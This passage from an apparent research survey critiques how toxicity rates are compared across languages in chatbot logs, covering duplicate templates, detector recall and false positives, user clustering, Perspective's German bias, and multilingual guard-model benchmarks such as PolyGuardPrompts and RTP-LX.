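Repetition is even more common in the newer data. Hicke and Tomlinson called a WildChat-4.8M conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 such templates, which made up 39% of the log. The most common template, an instruction to play a character in a group chat for a video game, accounts for 200,698 conversations. A Vietnamese request for questions and answers about a passage accounts for 21,045, and a French request to translate recipes accounts for 15,589. A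 common Russian template starts with English instructions and then switches to Russian, so its language label may depend on which part the language identifier gives more weight.

Removing repeated prompts can eliminate most of a dataset. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* started with 1,016,665 English conversations from WildChat-4.8M and had 247,830 left after filtering out repeated phrases. In the original WildChat, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single template in as many as 81,196 conversations, and kept 384,336 conversations after removing near-duplicates.

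Filtering can also change how languages compare. Chinese has slightly more turns than Russian in the full WildChat log. But in the roughly 181,000 WildChat conversations used by *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), Russian outnumbers Chinese by 22,877 to 6,434.

Not every repeated prompt comes from a harmless script. Zhao and colleagues identified seven jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet, most of them used to get sexual content. A filter for duplicates would delete many of these prompts along with the keyword requests. A study should therefore report results with and without repeated prompts, and look at what the filter removed in each language.

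### Whether people discuss the same topics in every language

Creo tested whether conversations in different languages cover different topics and concluded that users "engage with similar themes". This is some evidence against the worry about composition, because if similar themes meant the same mix of tasks in every language, composition could not explain his toxicity results.

He took the first user message of each conversation and used two multilingual models to turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, even when they are in different languages. He then calculated a silhouette score, which measures how well the messages separate into groups by language. For each message, let *a* be its average distance from other messages in its own language and *b* its average distance from messages in the nearest other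 language. The score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

The score approaches 1 if each language forms its own tight group and is near 0 if the groups overlap. Because the calculation is slow, Creo ran it on 20 random samples, each containing 5% of the data. The average was −0.121 with one model and −0.115 with the other, so language predicted very poorly where a message fell.

This is good evidence that the topics people discuss in different languages overlap. But two languages can cover the same topics in very different proportions, and this barely affects the silhouette score. Suppose the two invented languages, with 60% and 10% stories, have equal numbers of messages. Suppose also that two messages are 1 unit apart on average if they are about the same kind of task, and 1.2 units apart if they are not. A story in the first language is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.08 units from its own language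 and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.18 from the other, for a score of 0.08. The other messages in that language score −0.09. The average over both languages is about 0.04, which looks like almost complete overlap. Yet the first language has six times the share of stories, which more than tripled its flag rate in the earlier example.

A negative score isn't strong evidence of equal proportions either. With 28 languages, *b* is the smallest of 27 average distances. Some languages have so few conversations that a 5% sample would contain only one or two of their messages, and one of those is likely to be close to any given message by chance. For many messages, this makes *b* smaller than *a* and the score negative.

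Creo's test also covers only opening messages, while his toxicity analysis covers all messages. Toxic requests are a small part of each log, so doubling the number of erotic stories in one language would barely change an average across all topics.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, examined what users asked chatbots in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They describe users' interests as "remarkably similar", and writing was the most common task in every language, but its share ranged from 30% to 45%. If a detector flagged 10% of writing requests and 1% of everything else, that range alone would produce flag rates from 3.7% to about 5.1%.

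### How detector errors can reverse a ranking

Now suppose that the mix of tasks is identical and only the detector's errors differ. Flags come from toxic messages that the detector catches and from harmless messages that it flags by mistake, so

flag rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate.

Here are two more invented languages:

| | True rate | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate |
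|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 4% | 0.9 | 1% | 4.56% |
| Language B | 6% | 0.5 | 1% | 3.94% |

Language B has 50% more toxic messages than Language A but a lower flag rate, because the detector misses half of the toxic messages in Language B. A moderator who used flag rates to decide where to send staff would wrongly choose Language A.

Recall as low as 50% is plausible in a chat log. Zhao and colleagues manually checked WildChat messages that only one of their two detectors had flagged, and found that most were toxic. If all the flags were right, at least 10.46% of user turns were toxic, while OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of all user turns. Its recall could then be no higher than 58%, and Detoxify's no higher than 78%. These are rough limits for all languages together. Recall in a particular language could be higher or lower, and researchers have tested for such differences by giving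 detectors the same text in several languages.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate. Write *f* for the flag rate, *p* for the true rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate. Then

*f* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F* = *F* + *p*(*R* − *F*),

and therefore

*p* = (*f* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It gives (0.0456 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.04 for Language A and (0.0394 − 0.01) / (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.06 for Language B, which are the true rates in the table.

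In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly. A researcher might estimate recall for Language B by collecting 100 toxic messages and finding that the detector catches 50. The 95% confidence interval for recall would then run from about 40% to 60%, which gives a corrected true rate between 7.5% (at 40% recall) and 5.0% (at 60%). With only 20 toxic messages, 10 of them caught, the interval for recall widens to between 30% and 70%. The true rate could then be from 4.3% to 10.1%, even if the flag rate and the false positive rate were known exactly.

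Small mistakes in the false positive rate do even more damage. If Language B's false positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, the same flag rate of 3.94% would imply a true rate of about 4.0%, no higher than Language A's. At 3% it would imply 2.0%. The reason shows up in the approximate variance of the corrected rate, assuming independent estimates:

Var(*p*) ≈ [Var(*f*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*F*) + *p*² Var(*R*)] / (*R* − *F*)².

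For Language B, an error in the false positive rate *F* is multiplied by 1 − *p*, which is 0.94, and an error in recall *R* is multiplied by *p*, which is 0.06. An error of one percentage point in *F* therefore has about sixteen times the effect of the same error in *R*.

The correction becomes less certain for languages that the detector handles badly. As recall falls towards the false positive rate, the denominator, *R* − *F*, approaches zero and the uncertainty grows without limit. When the two rates are equal, the detector flags toxic and harmless messages equally often, so no correction can recover the toxicity rate from its flags.

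The error rates must also be measured on text like that in the log. A detector may catch 90% of insults in news comments but a much smaller share of erotic stories, so recall measured on comments would give the wrong correction for WildChat, where most flagged messages are sexual.

### Small samples and heavy users

Even a perfect detector gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate in a language with few messages. If it flags 5 of 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 11%. With 500 flags in 10,000 messages, the interval narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%. Even if none of 30 messages is flagged, the underlying rate could still be almost 10%.

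Distinguishing a 4% flag rate from a 6% one takes about 1,900 messages in each language, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the messages are independent, but in chat logs they aren't, because someone who asks for one erotic story often asks for several more. A user's tenth request adds much less information about other speakers of the language than a new user's first request.

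Zhao and colleagues counted copied jailbreak prompts. The most common one, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, or about 18 times per user. A group that small makes little difference to the flag rate in English, the largest part of the log. In a language with a few hundred conversations, two or three such users could determine the flag rate.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each user sends *m* messages, it is

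1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between flags on messages from the same user. It is 0 if knowing that one message was flagged gives no information about that user's others, and 1 if a user's messages are always all flagged or all unflagged. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. Telling 4% from 6% would then take more than 12,000 messages per language. Real logs are usually worse because a few users send far more than the average.

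Creo's significance tests appear to treat every message as independent, which makes their p-values too small. The Bonferroni correction doesn't help, since it adjusts only for the number of comparisons. The difference he found between English and Portuguese rests on many thousands of conversations and may well remain significant in a better test. The Swedish result is more doubtful. Swedish differed significantly from 19 of the 27 other languages, while English, with far more data, differed from eight. Only 211 Swedish conversations had three or more messages, so a few people holding long conversations could have produced much of that result.

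One solution is to resample users instead of messages. The researcher draws users at random from the log, with replacement, until the sample has as many users as the original, keeping all of a user's messages each time that user is drawn. Repeating this a thousand times and calculating the flag rate each time gives a confidence interval that accounts for heavy users.

It is hard to tell which conversations come from the same user. WildChat identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some people's addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. A university or company may also put many people behind one address. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to exclude shared networks from WildChat-4.8M by dropping addresses with unusually many conversations, countries, states or languages. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the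 log. Users are even harder to tell apart in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because its public records have IDs for conversations but not for users.

Automated scripts need separate treatment, since one script may run from many addresses. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) looked for repeated stretches of text in each user's English WildChat messages and removed 5,777 accounts as scripted, leaving 92,557. A comparison between languages would need to apply the same filter to every language and check that it works equally well for writing systems such as Chinese, where 120 characters hold much more text than in English.

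### What a claim about speakers would need

A count is enough to show that the detector flagged more Dutch messages than Polish ones on this website, but showing that Dutch speakers are more toxic to chatbots than Polish speakers requires evidence that the difference remains after accounting for everything described above. Most of that evidence could be gathered for the larger languages.

The most valuable step would be for native speakers to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages in each language. The flagged sample gives the detector's precision, and the unflagged sample gives the share of toxic messages among those it passed. The true rate is then

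flag rate × precision + (1 − flag rate) × share of unflagged messages that are toxic.

This avoids borrowing error rates from another kind of text. It also shows whether the detector misses more toxic messages in one language than in another, which checking only the flags would not. In the earlier example, the detector's precision is 79% in Language A and 76% in Language B, so its flags look about equally trustworthy. But among 1,000 unflagged messages in each language, the labellers would find about 4 toxic ones in Language A and 31 in Language B. Allowing for chance in those counts, the estimated true rates would be 3.7% to 4.6% for Language A and 5.1% to 7.2% for Language B, which is precise enough to rank the languages correctly. Languages with only a few hundred messages in the log can't supply samples of that size.

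The labellers could record the task and correct the language label at the same time. The researcher could then compare languages within the same task, model and period, calculate confidence intervals by user, and repeat the analysis without templates. A difference that appeared in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, analysed separately, would be more convincing than one that appeared only when the two were pooled.

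Another check is to compare flag rates for people who write in two languages. If the same users get flagged more often in English than in Ukrainian for similar requests, the difference can't come from English and Ukrainian having different users. It could still come from the detector, so this comparison also needs hand labels. People may also choose a language to suit the task, such as by switching to English for a jailbreak prompt they found online.

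WildChat's users are visitors to one website and may not represent everyone who speaks their languages. The United States, Britain and Canada account for about 27% of users by IP address, but 53% of turns are in English, so much of the English probably comes from people elsewhere, many of whom may have another first language. The site's visitors also had unusual interests. Hicke and Tomlinson classified 21.6% of conversations by WildChat's less active users as creative writing, compared with 3.5% for Copilot's less active users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which compares WildChat users in several countries, warns that its results are descriptive and do not show nationally representative differences. A claim about Dutch or Polish speakers in general would need a sample recruited to represent them.

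## Tests that give detectors the same text in different languages

Hand-labelling samples of a chat log in every language is slow and expensive. Parallel text, which is the same content in two or more languages, offers a cheaper way to look for detector errors. If a German message scores 0.6 and its English translation scores 0.1, the gap must come from the detector or the translation, because both versions share the same user, topic and task.

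The main weakness of these tests is translation. If a program translates a vulgar German insult into a mild English one, the English version should get a lower score. A good test needs evidence that the translations are as toxic as the originals. It also needs a way to tell which score is wrong, since a gap between German and English could mean that the detector is too harsh on German or too lenient on English. Human judges can decide this, and comparison with a third language can help.

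### Perspective's error on German

In a study published in June 2025, Nogara and colleagues examined Perspective's general toxicity scores for German text. They first picked random moments between 2018 and 2021 and, for each one, collected the 500 most recent tweets from each of 11 European countries, until they had 2.67 million tweets. The median score was 0.075 for tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 0.023 for tweets from the other eight countries. This comparison proves little by itself, because people in different countries tweet about different things.

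The researchers then compared only tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, 1.2 million in German and 1.5 million in Italian. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.026 for the Italian ones. German speakers could still have been angrier about vaccines, so the researchers translated the tweets into English with Argos Translate and scored them again. The median for the German tweets fell to 0.012.

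| Texts compared | Median score, German | Median score, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets, German-speaking countries and eight others | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets, German and Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| German vaccine tweets, original and English translation | 0.132 | 0.012 |

To check whether the translation program had removed the swearing, Nogara and colleagues took a random sample of 10,000 tweets and subtracted each translation's score from the original's. The median difference was 0.085 for German but −0.006 for Italian, so translation into English did not generally lower the scores. They also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into German and English, and report similar results. This second check is more convincing because if machine translation softened the tweets, it should have softened the German versions too, yet Perspective still scored those higher.

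The paper describes the German tweets as 8.5% more toxic than their English translations, which understates the gap. The difference is 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, about seven times the median score of the translations.

Nogara and colleagues also simulated a moderation rule that removes every tweet scoring above a threshold. At 0.7, the rule removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Few of the English versions score that high, so the tenfold ratio may involve only a small share of all tweets. The researchers report a median increase of 429.94 "percentage points" across the thresholds they tried. This must be a relative increase, because a share cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. For every 100 tweets that the rule removed in English, it removed about 430 more in German, or 530 altogether. The researchers' summary, "more than 4 times", is therefore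 cautious.

The gap was widest for the tweets with the highest German scores, and the correlation between the German score and the gap was 0.9. Nogara and colleagues conclude that the bias is stronger for more toxic tweets. But much of that correlation comes from how the gap is calculated. When nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the German score minus the English score nearly equals the German score.

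### Spikes that nobody has explained

The distribution of German scores also looked wrong, with sharp spikes where Perspective gave many tweets the same score. In the other languages, the number of tweets fell smoothly as the score rose. The most common values, rounded to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all German scores. Different sentences should almost never match that closely, so the spikes suggest a fault in the model.

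The researchers tried several explanations:

- Special characters such as ä, ö and ü were not the cause. German tweets with and without them had nearly the same median (0.08 and 0.07) and the same spikes, while Swedish tweets, which use similar letters, had none.
- No particular word was responsible. Common words such as *nicht* ("not") and *die* ("the") appeared more often in tweets with the suspicious scores, but the spikes remained in tweets without them. Two simple classifiers could not predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of those scores.
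- The problem was not limited to Twitter. German summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages scored higher than the English summaries of the same pages, again with spikes. These pairs share a subject but are not exact translations. Summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese had no such spikes.

Nogara and colleagues scored the random tweets in September 2022 and the other texts in the last four months of 2023, so the fault lasted at least a year. They could not inspect the model to find the cause. In *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, an article from one of the institutes involved, Lee writes that the cause is still unknown and that the team may test whether detectors built from language models have the same problem.

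Perspective also scores some abusive text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A moderator using one threshold for English, German and Hindi would remove too much in German and too little in Hindi.

None of this explains why German ranks near the top in Creo's comparison of chat logs, because his scores came from OpenAI's tool.

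### OpenAI's old and new moderation models

OpenAI replaced the model behind its Moderation API on September 26, 2024. Its announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), compares the new and previous models on the same internal test in 40 languages. The new model did 42% better overall and improved in 39 of the 40 languages (98%). The largest gains were in three Indian languages: Telugu (6.4 times better), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

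OpenAI measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. To draw the curve, a tester gradually lowers the threshold and plots precision against recall at each step. A perfect detector has an AUPRC of 1, while one that scores texts at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of unsafe texts in the test.

Since the area cannot exceed 1, a 6.4-fold improvement means the older model scored at most 1/6.4, or 0.16, in Telugu. The same calculation gives at most 0.18 in Bengali and 0.22 in Marathi. If about 16% of the Telugu texts were unsafe, the older model would have done no better than random scoring.

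OpenAI acknowledged that the older model "had limited support for non-English languages". It also reported that the new model performs better in nine other languages, including German, Polish, Portuguese and Chinese, than the older one did in English.

The scores in Creo's study came from the older model or an even earlier version. He took them from the two logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and WildChat (Zhao and colleagues, May 2024), which were both published before the new model existed. His data also lacks the two "illicit" categories that OpenAI added with the new model.

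This makes his ranking less reliable, especially the low positions. But missed messages alone could explain the eight- or ninefold gap between English and Ukrainian only if recall in Ukrainian were roughly an eighth of recall in English. That would be about as severe as the failure in Telugu, and OpenAI does not list Ukrainian among its largest improvements. Weak support outside English also doesn't explain why Catalan and Dutch scored as high as English.

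It is also uncertain whether the older model's scores are generally too high or too low in languages where its AUPRC is low, because AUPRC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks texts. The new model is free to use, and running it over both logs would show how much of Creo's ranking stays the same.

Even the new model does better in English. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested it on several collections of harmful and harmless text. The F1 scores below combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), on a scale from 0 to 100. The new model scored 74.4 on English messages that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools, and 68.1 on machine translations of them. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, it scored 82.6 in English and 66.9 in other languages. Code-switching lowered its score on similar requests from 82.8 to 74.2, and lowered Perspective's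 much further, from 53.8 to 32.5.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC by category, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. It does not report AUPRC by language, so a developer who wants to know how well the tool works in Swedish has to test it.

### PolyGuardPrompts, one test in 17 languages

Most recent guard models have been tested on PolyGuardPrompts, a collection of about 29,000 prompts with replies that Kumar and colleagues released in 2025. They used GPT-4o to translate the test portion of WildGuardMix, an English data set, into 16 other languages, so each language has the same 1,709 conversations. They kept the original labels for harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

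To check the translations, Kumar and colleagues recruited speakers of each language and showed them 50 examples from this test and a larger training set. Three people judged each example, and they gave the translations an average quality score of 81 out of 100.

Translation rarely changed the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful, at least in this small sample. Agreement between the majority verdicts on the English text and its translation was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between individual judges was only 0.46, so people often disagreed about whether a text was harmful.

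Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, ran many guard models on PolyGuardPrompts and published accuracy, precision and recall across all the languages together. Those three numbers are enough to work out that about 43% of the prompts and 18% of the replies are harmful, and from there to calculate the false positive rates:

| Guard model | Prompts: recall | Prompts: false positive rate | Replies: recall | Replies: false positive rate |
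|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 34% | 2.0% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 2.0% | 57% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 75% | 2.7% | 71% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 87% | 8.5% | 85% | 5.6% |
| SingGuard-8B | 89% | 9.7% | 88% | 4.9% |

ShieldGemma misses two-thirds of the harmful prompts. Its low false positive rate doesn't show that it works well, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. For this reason, *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 guard models on multilingual tests, highlights the best false positive rates only among models with recall of at least 0.5.

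The two rows for Qwen3Guard come from the same model, which can label a text "controversial". The strict setting counts those texts as unsafe, which catches another 12% of harmful prompts but triples the rate of false alarms.

More of these models' flags would be wrong on an ordinary chat log, where far fewer prompts are harmful. If 5% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of SingGuard-8B's flags on prompts would be correct.

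### Errors by language

An average over 17 languages can hide a complete failure in one of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on a guard model that checks only prompts, gives error rates by language group. These are the results for the smaller of its two versions:

| Language group | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 22.1% |
| European and Semitic | 99.0% | 16.2% |
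| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 98.6% | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 98.0% | 22.9% |
| Indic | 94.2% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 91.3% | 62.7% |

The report calls this an internal test, but the numbers fit PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. Weighting each language group by how many of those languages it contains gives an average false positive rate of 23.9%, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation also matches the figure for the larger version. If the test is PolyGuardPrompts, the "Indic" row covers only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" row covers only Thai.

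The text of the report compares these rates with a 4.3% rate for English from a different set of tests. Within the same table, the model does about as well in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic as in English, and better in the European languages. The serious failures are in Hindi and Thai, where it flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts. The larger version still flags 61% in Hindi and 53% in Thai.

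Errors this large would obscure any real difference between languages. Suppose 5% of prompts in each language are harmful, and the smaller model makes errors at the rates in the table. It would flag 26% of English prompts (0.05 × 99.7% + 0.95 × 22.1%) and 70% of Hindi prompts (0.05 × 94.2% + 0.95 × 68.5%). Both rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because some of the test's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

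The next guard from the same company has the opposite problem with Hindi. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested a model that checks replies, using the replies in PolyGuardPrompts. Of roughly 300 harmful replies in each language, the model missed 4.6% in English (about 14) and 22.2% in Hindi (about 67). A moderator therefore can't assume that detectors are generally too strict or too lenient in Hindi, and has to test the particular model.

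High recall on replies can also be misleading. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their English model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs, because it had learned to base its labels mostly on the prompt rather than the reply. A guard that relies on the prompt in this way could still score well on a test where harmful replies mostly follow harmful prompts.

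The English labels behind PolyGuardPrompts may contain errors too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 of its model's apparent mistakes on English tests, including the source of PolyGuardPrompts. The developers decided that 77% of the supposedly missed harmful prompts were harmless, such as a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". They were judging their own model by their own rules, so the true figure may be lower. Wrong labels matter less for comparing languages than for measuring recall in any one language, because every language has the same labels.

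The test's English origin is a bigger limitation for anyone moderating other languages. Like Detoxify's translated training data, the test contains little abuse specific to one language. A detector could therefore do equally well in all 17 languages and still miss much of the abuse people write in Thai or Polish.

### Perspective's unannounced changes and its shutdown

Comparing a detector's scores across languages assumes that the detector stays the same. Perspective did not. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 English text fragments that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. In the published data, 21,744 prompts had scores above 0.5. In February 2023, only 11,676 of the prompts did. (The paper calls this a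 49% drop, but its counts give 46%.)

The changes also affected comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing output of 37 models in HELM, a public ranking that was only about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models got different results and 24 changed places. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The researchers found no announcement that would explain the largest shifts, and Jigsaw had said that it could not notify users of every update.

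The update can also create a false difference between languages. If one team scored French comments in 2020 and another scored English comments in 2023, part of the gap between their results could come from the update. Nogara and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they scored the German vaccine tweets and the translations within the same four months.

Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluated it against other detectors or labelled data, 61 used it to test language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 18 critiqued it. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check the results in those papers by rescoring the texts with Perspective.

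Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so that researchers can compare future detectors with Perspective. The archive can't replace the service for tests like the German one, which need scores for new translations. The team has asked Jigsaw to release the separate model versions for each language and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the training data. Without the models, the cause of the German spikes will probably remain unknown.

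The same researchers warn that OpenAI's moderation tool could leave the field in a similar position. It is free, one company controls it, and developers usually access it as "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can point to a different model at any time. The researchers recommend detectors with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, which can still be run after the maker stops supporting them.

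## Native speakers' judgements and the causes of detector error

Many insults don't come from English, so a test translated from English, such as PolyGuardPrompts, leaves them out. In India, for example, some people use "shuttlecock", the feathered cone from badminton, as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. A program that translated such a comment into English would turn it into a remark about sport.

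The example comes from *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 experts on moderation and language tools. Most of them worked on Tamil, Swahili, Quechua or Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), and fifteen were native speakers of one of these languages. Their accounts show how detectors go wrong, though not how often.

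Translation can also change the harms it does cover. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard test sets), 27 of them about safety. The developers of one benchmark found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and softened other passages. Another team cut the error rate of its Bengali translations from 71% to 12%, but only by having a language model rewrite them and people correct the result. The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites similar evidence that some harms change meaning in translation and detectors then miss them.

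*Omnilingual MT* (2026) is more reassuring. It compares toxicity scores before and after translation in a test covering 207 languages, and concludes that four translation systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the original. But the test measured toxicity that translation adds, so it is weak evidence about insults that translation removes. The scores also came from an automatic detector. If that detector doesn't recognise "shuttlecock" as an insult, it will rate both the original and the translation as harmless, and the comparison will show no loss.

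Mustafa and Wu say that test data is produced mainly by translating from English. Native speakers wrote all the material in only eight of the 37 benchmarks, while 25 mix native, translated and machine-generated text. They also score each safety benchmark from 0 to 18 on its language, cultural grounding and reporting. These scores are rough, since a second reviewer who rescored 12 benchmarks gave exactly the same rating only 51% of the time. Still, the gap between PolyGuard (8 points) and RTP-LX (14, the joint highest) reflects a real difference in how the two were built.

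### RTP-LX, a test built by native speakers

For *RTP-LX*, De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) assembled about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages. They began with 1,000 English fragments of Reddit text from RealToxicityPrompts. Half the fragments were toxic, and the rest were mild openings of sentences that turned toxic.

One professional translator per language then transcreated the fragments, keeping the intent but replacing American references with local ones where those would work better. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington became Toussaint Louverture. The translators kept many references because they saw no need to replace a name as widely known as Donald Trump's.

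A smaller part of RTP-LX has no English source. For every language except English, the team collected 50 to 100 prompts that contained no openly toxic words, were hard to translate into English, and could lead to a reply that would offend a native speaker. One Thai example is "What is the role of a monarch in a country?" The question seems harmless, but criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences in Thailand. Such prompts were hard to find, so the team drew on existing data sets for Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

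Three professional annotators per language, none of them the translator, scored every text. They rated overall toxicity from 1 to 5, and bias, identity attacks, insults, microaggressions, self-harm, sexual content and violence from 1 to 3. A microaggression is a subtle slight, such as asking someone where they are "really from".

In May 2024, de Wynter and colleagues gave the same scoring task to ten language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The models chose exactly the same score as the human majority acceptably often, and Llama Guard did so most often.

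That measure can flatter a model that has learned very little. Suppose the annotators find no self-harm in 90 of 100 prompts. A model that always answers "none" agrees with them 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the model that always answers "none", observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. De Wynter and colleagues used weighted kappa, which penalises a score more the further it is from the human score.

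On weighted kappa, Llama Guard dropped from first place to second last. It raised almost no false alarms on harmless text, but it also failed to detect insults or overall toxicity, so its high agreement probably came from answering "none" most of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did best, averaging about 0.40, compared with an average of 0.62 among the human annotators.

Most of the ten models could detect violence, sexual content and insults reasonably well, but none was good at detecting microaggressions, bias or identity attacks. Human raters agreed about as much on these subtle categories as on the others, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the models' poor results. The models tended to choose the lowest or highest score and skip the middle one, which was meant for text that is harmful only in context. This causes both missed harm and false alarms. Gemma 2B had the highest false alarm rate, flagging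 up to 40% of harmless texts.

Agreement with humans was also lower for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, by up to about 10%. This grouping is doubtful in places, since the paper's table lists Standard Chinese as having less online data than Swahili.

A word list, tested for comparison, flagged only 24% of the toxic prompts, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. It did about eight percentage points worse on the culture-specific prompts, as expected from the way they were chosen. Most of RTP-LX therefore requires a detector to understand what a sentence means. The test is limited, however, because most of it still derives from American Reddit posts, it covers few dialects, and newer models have replaced the ones it ranked.

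### The same guard models on two tests

*SingGuard* reports results for newer guard models on both RTP-LX and PolyGuardPrompts. The main measure is again F1, which combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 1. On prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B in its loose setting has an F1 of 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on RTP-LX. Its precision is above 0.95 on both tests, but its recall drops from 0.75 to 0.35.

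The model's results in its strict setting make it doubtful that it copes with translated harms but fails on those native speakers see. The table also shows how a program that flagged every prompt would score. The false positive rates and the last row are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 75% of the RTP-LX prompts are harmful, compared with 43% in PolyGuardPrompts.

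| Guard model, judging prompts | F1, PolyGuardPrompts | F1, RTP-LX | Recall, RTP-LX | False positive rate, RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 0.84 | 0.52 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.88 | 0.86 | 83% | 29% |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 86% | 19% |
| Flagging everything | 0.60 | 0.86 | 100% | 100% |

The strict setting differs only in counting "controversial" texts as unsafe, so the model had labelled about half of the harmful RTP-LX prompts "controversial" rather than "unsafe". Much of the fall from 0.84 to 0.52 therefore depends on the model's threshold for labelling a text unsafe.

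The strict setting's F1 score of 0.86 is also unimpressive, because flagging everything earns the same score. F1 doesn't count harmless texts that a detector correctly leaves alone, so false alarms lower it very little when three-quarters of a test is harmful. The strict setting flagged 29% of the harmless prompts in RTP-LX, compared with 8.5% in PolyGuardPrompts.

The tests also contain different kinds of text. PolyGuardPrompts consists of requests to a chatbot, labelled by whether they are harmful, while RTP-LX is mostly fragments of Reddit comments, rated for how toxic they are. A guard model trained to stop dangerous requests might reasonably not flag a rude fragment. RTP-LX is not always the harder test, though. On replies, every model in the comparison scored higher on RTP-LX, but about 95% of the replies there are harmful, so flagging everything would score 0.97, the same as the best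 model.

The comparison shows that a good result on one multilingual test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. To isolate the effect of translation, researchers would have to run the same guard model on translated and native-written prompts of the same kind, with the same labels and the same share of harmful prompts.

### Scarce and translated training data

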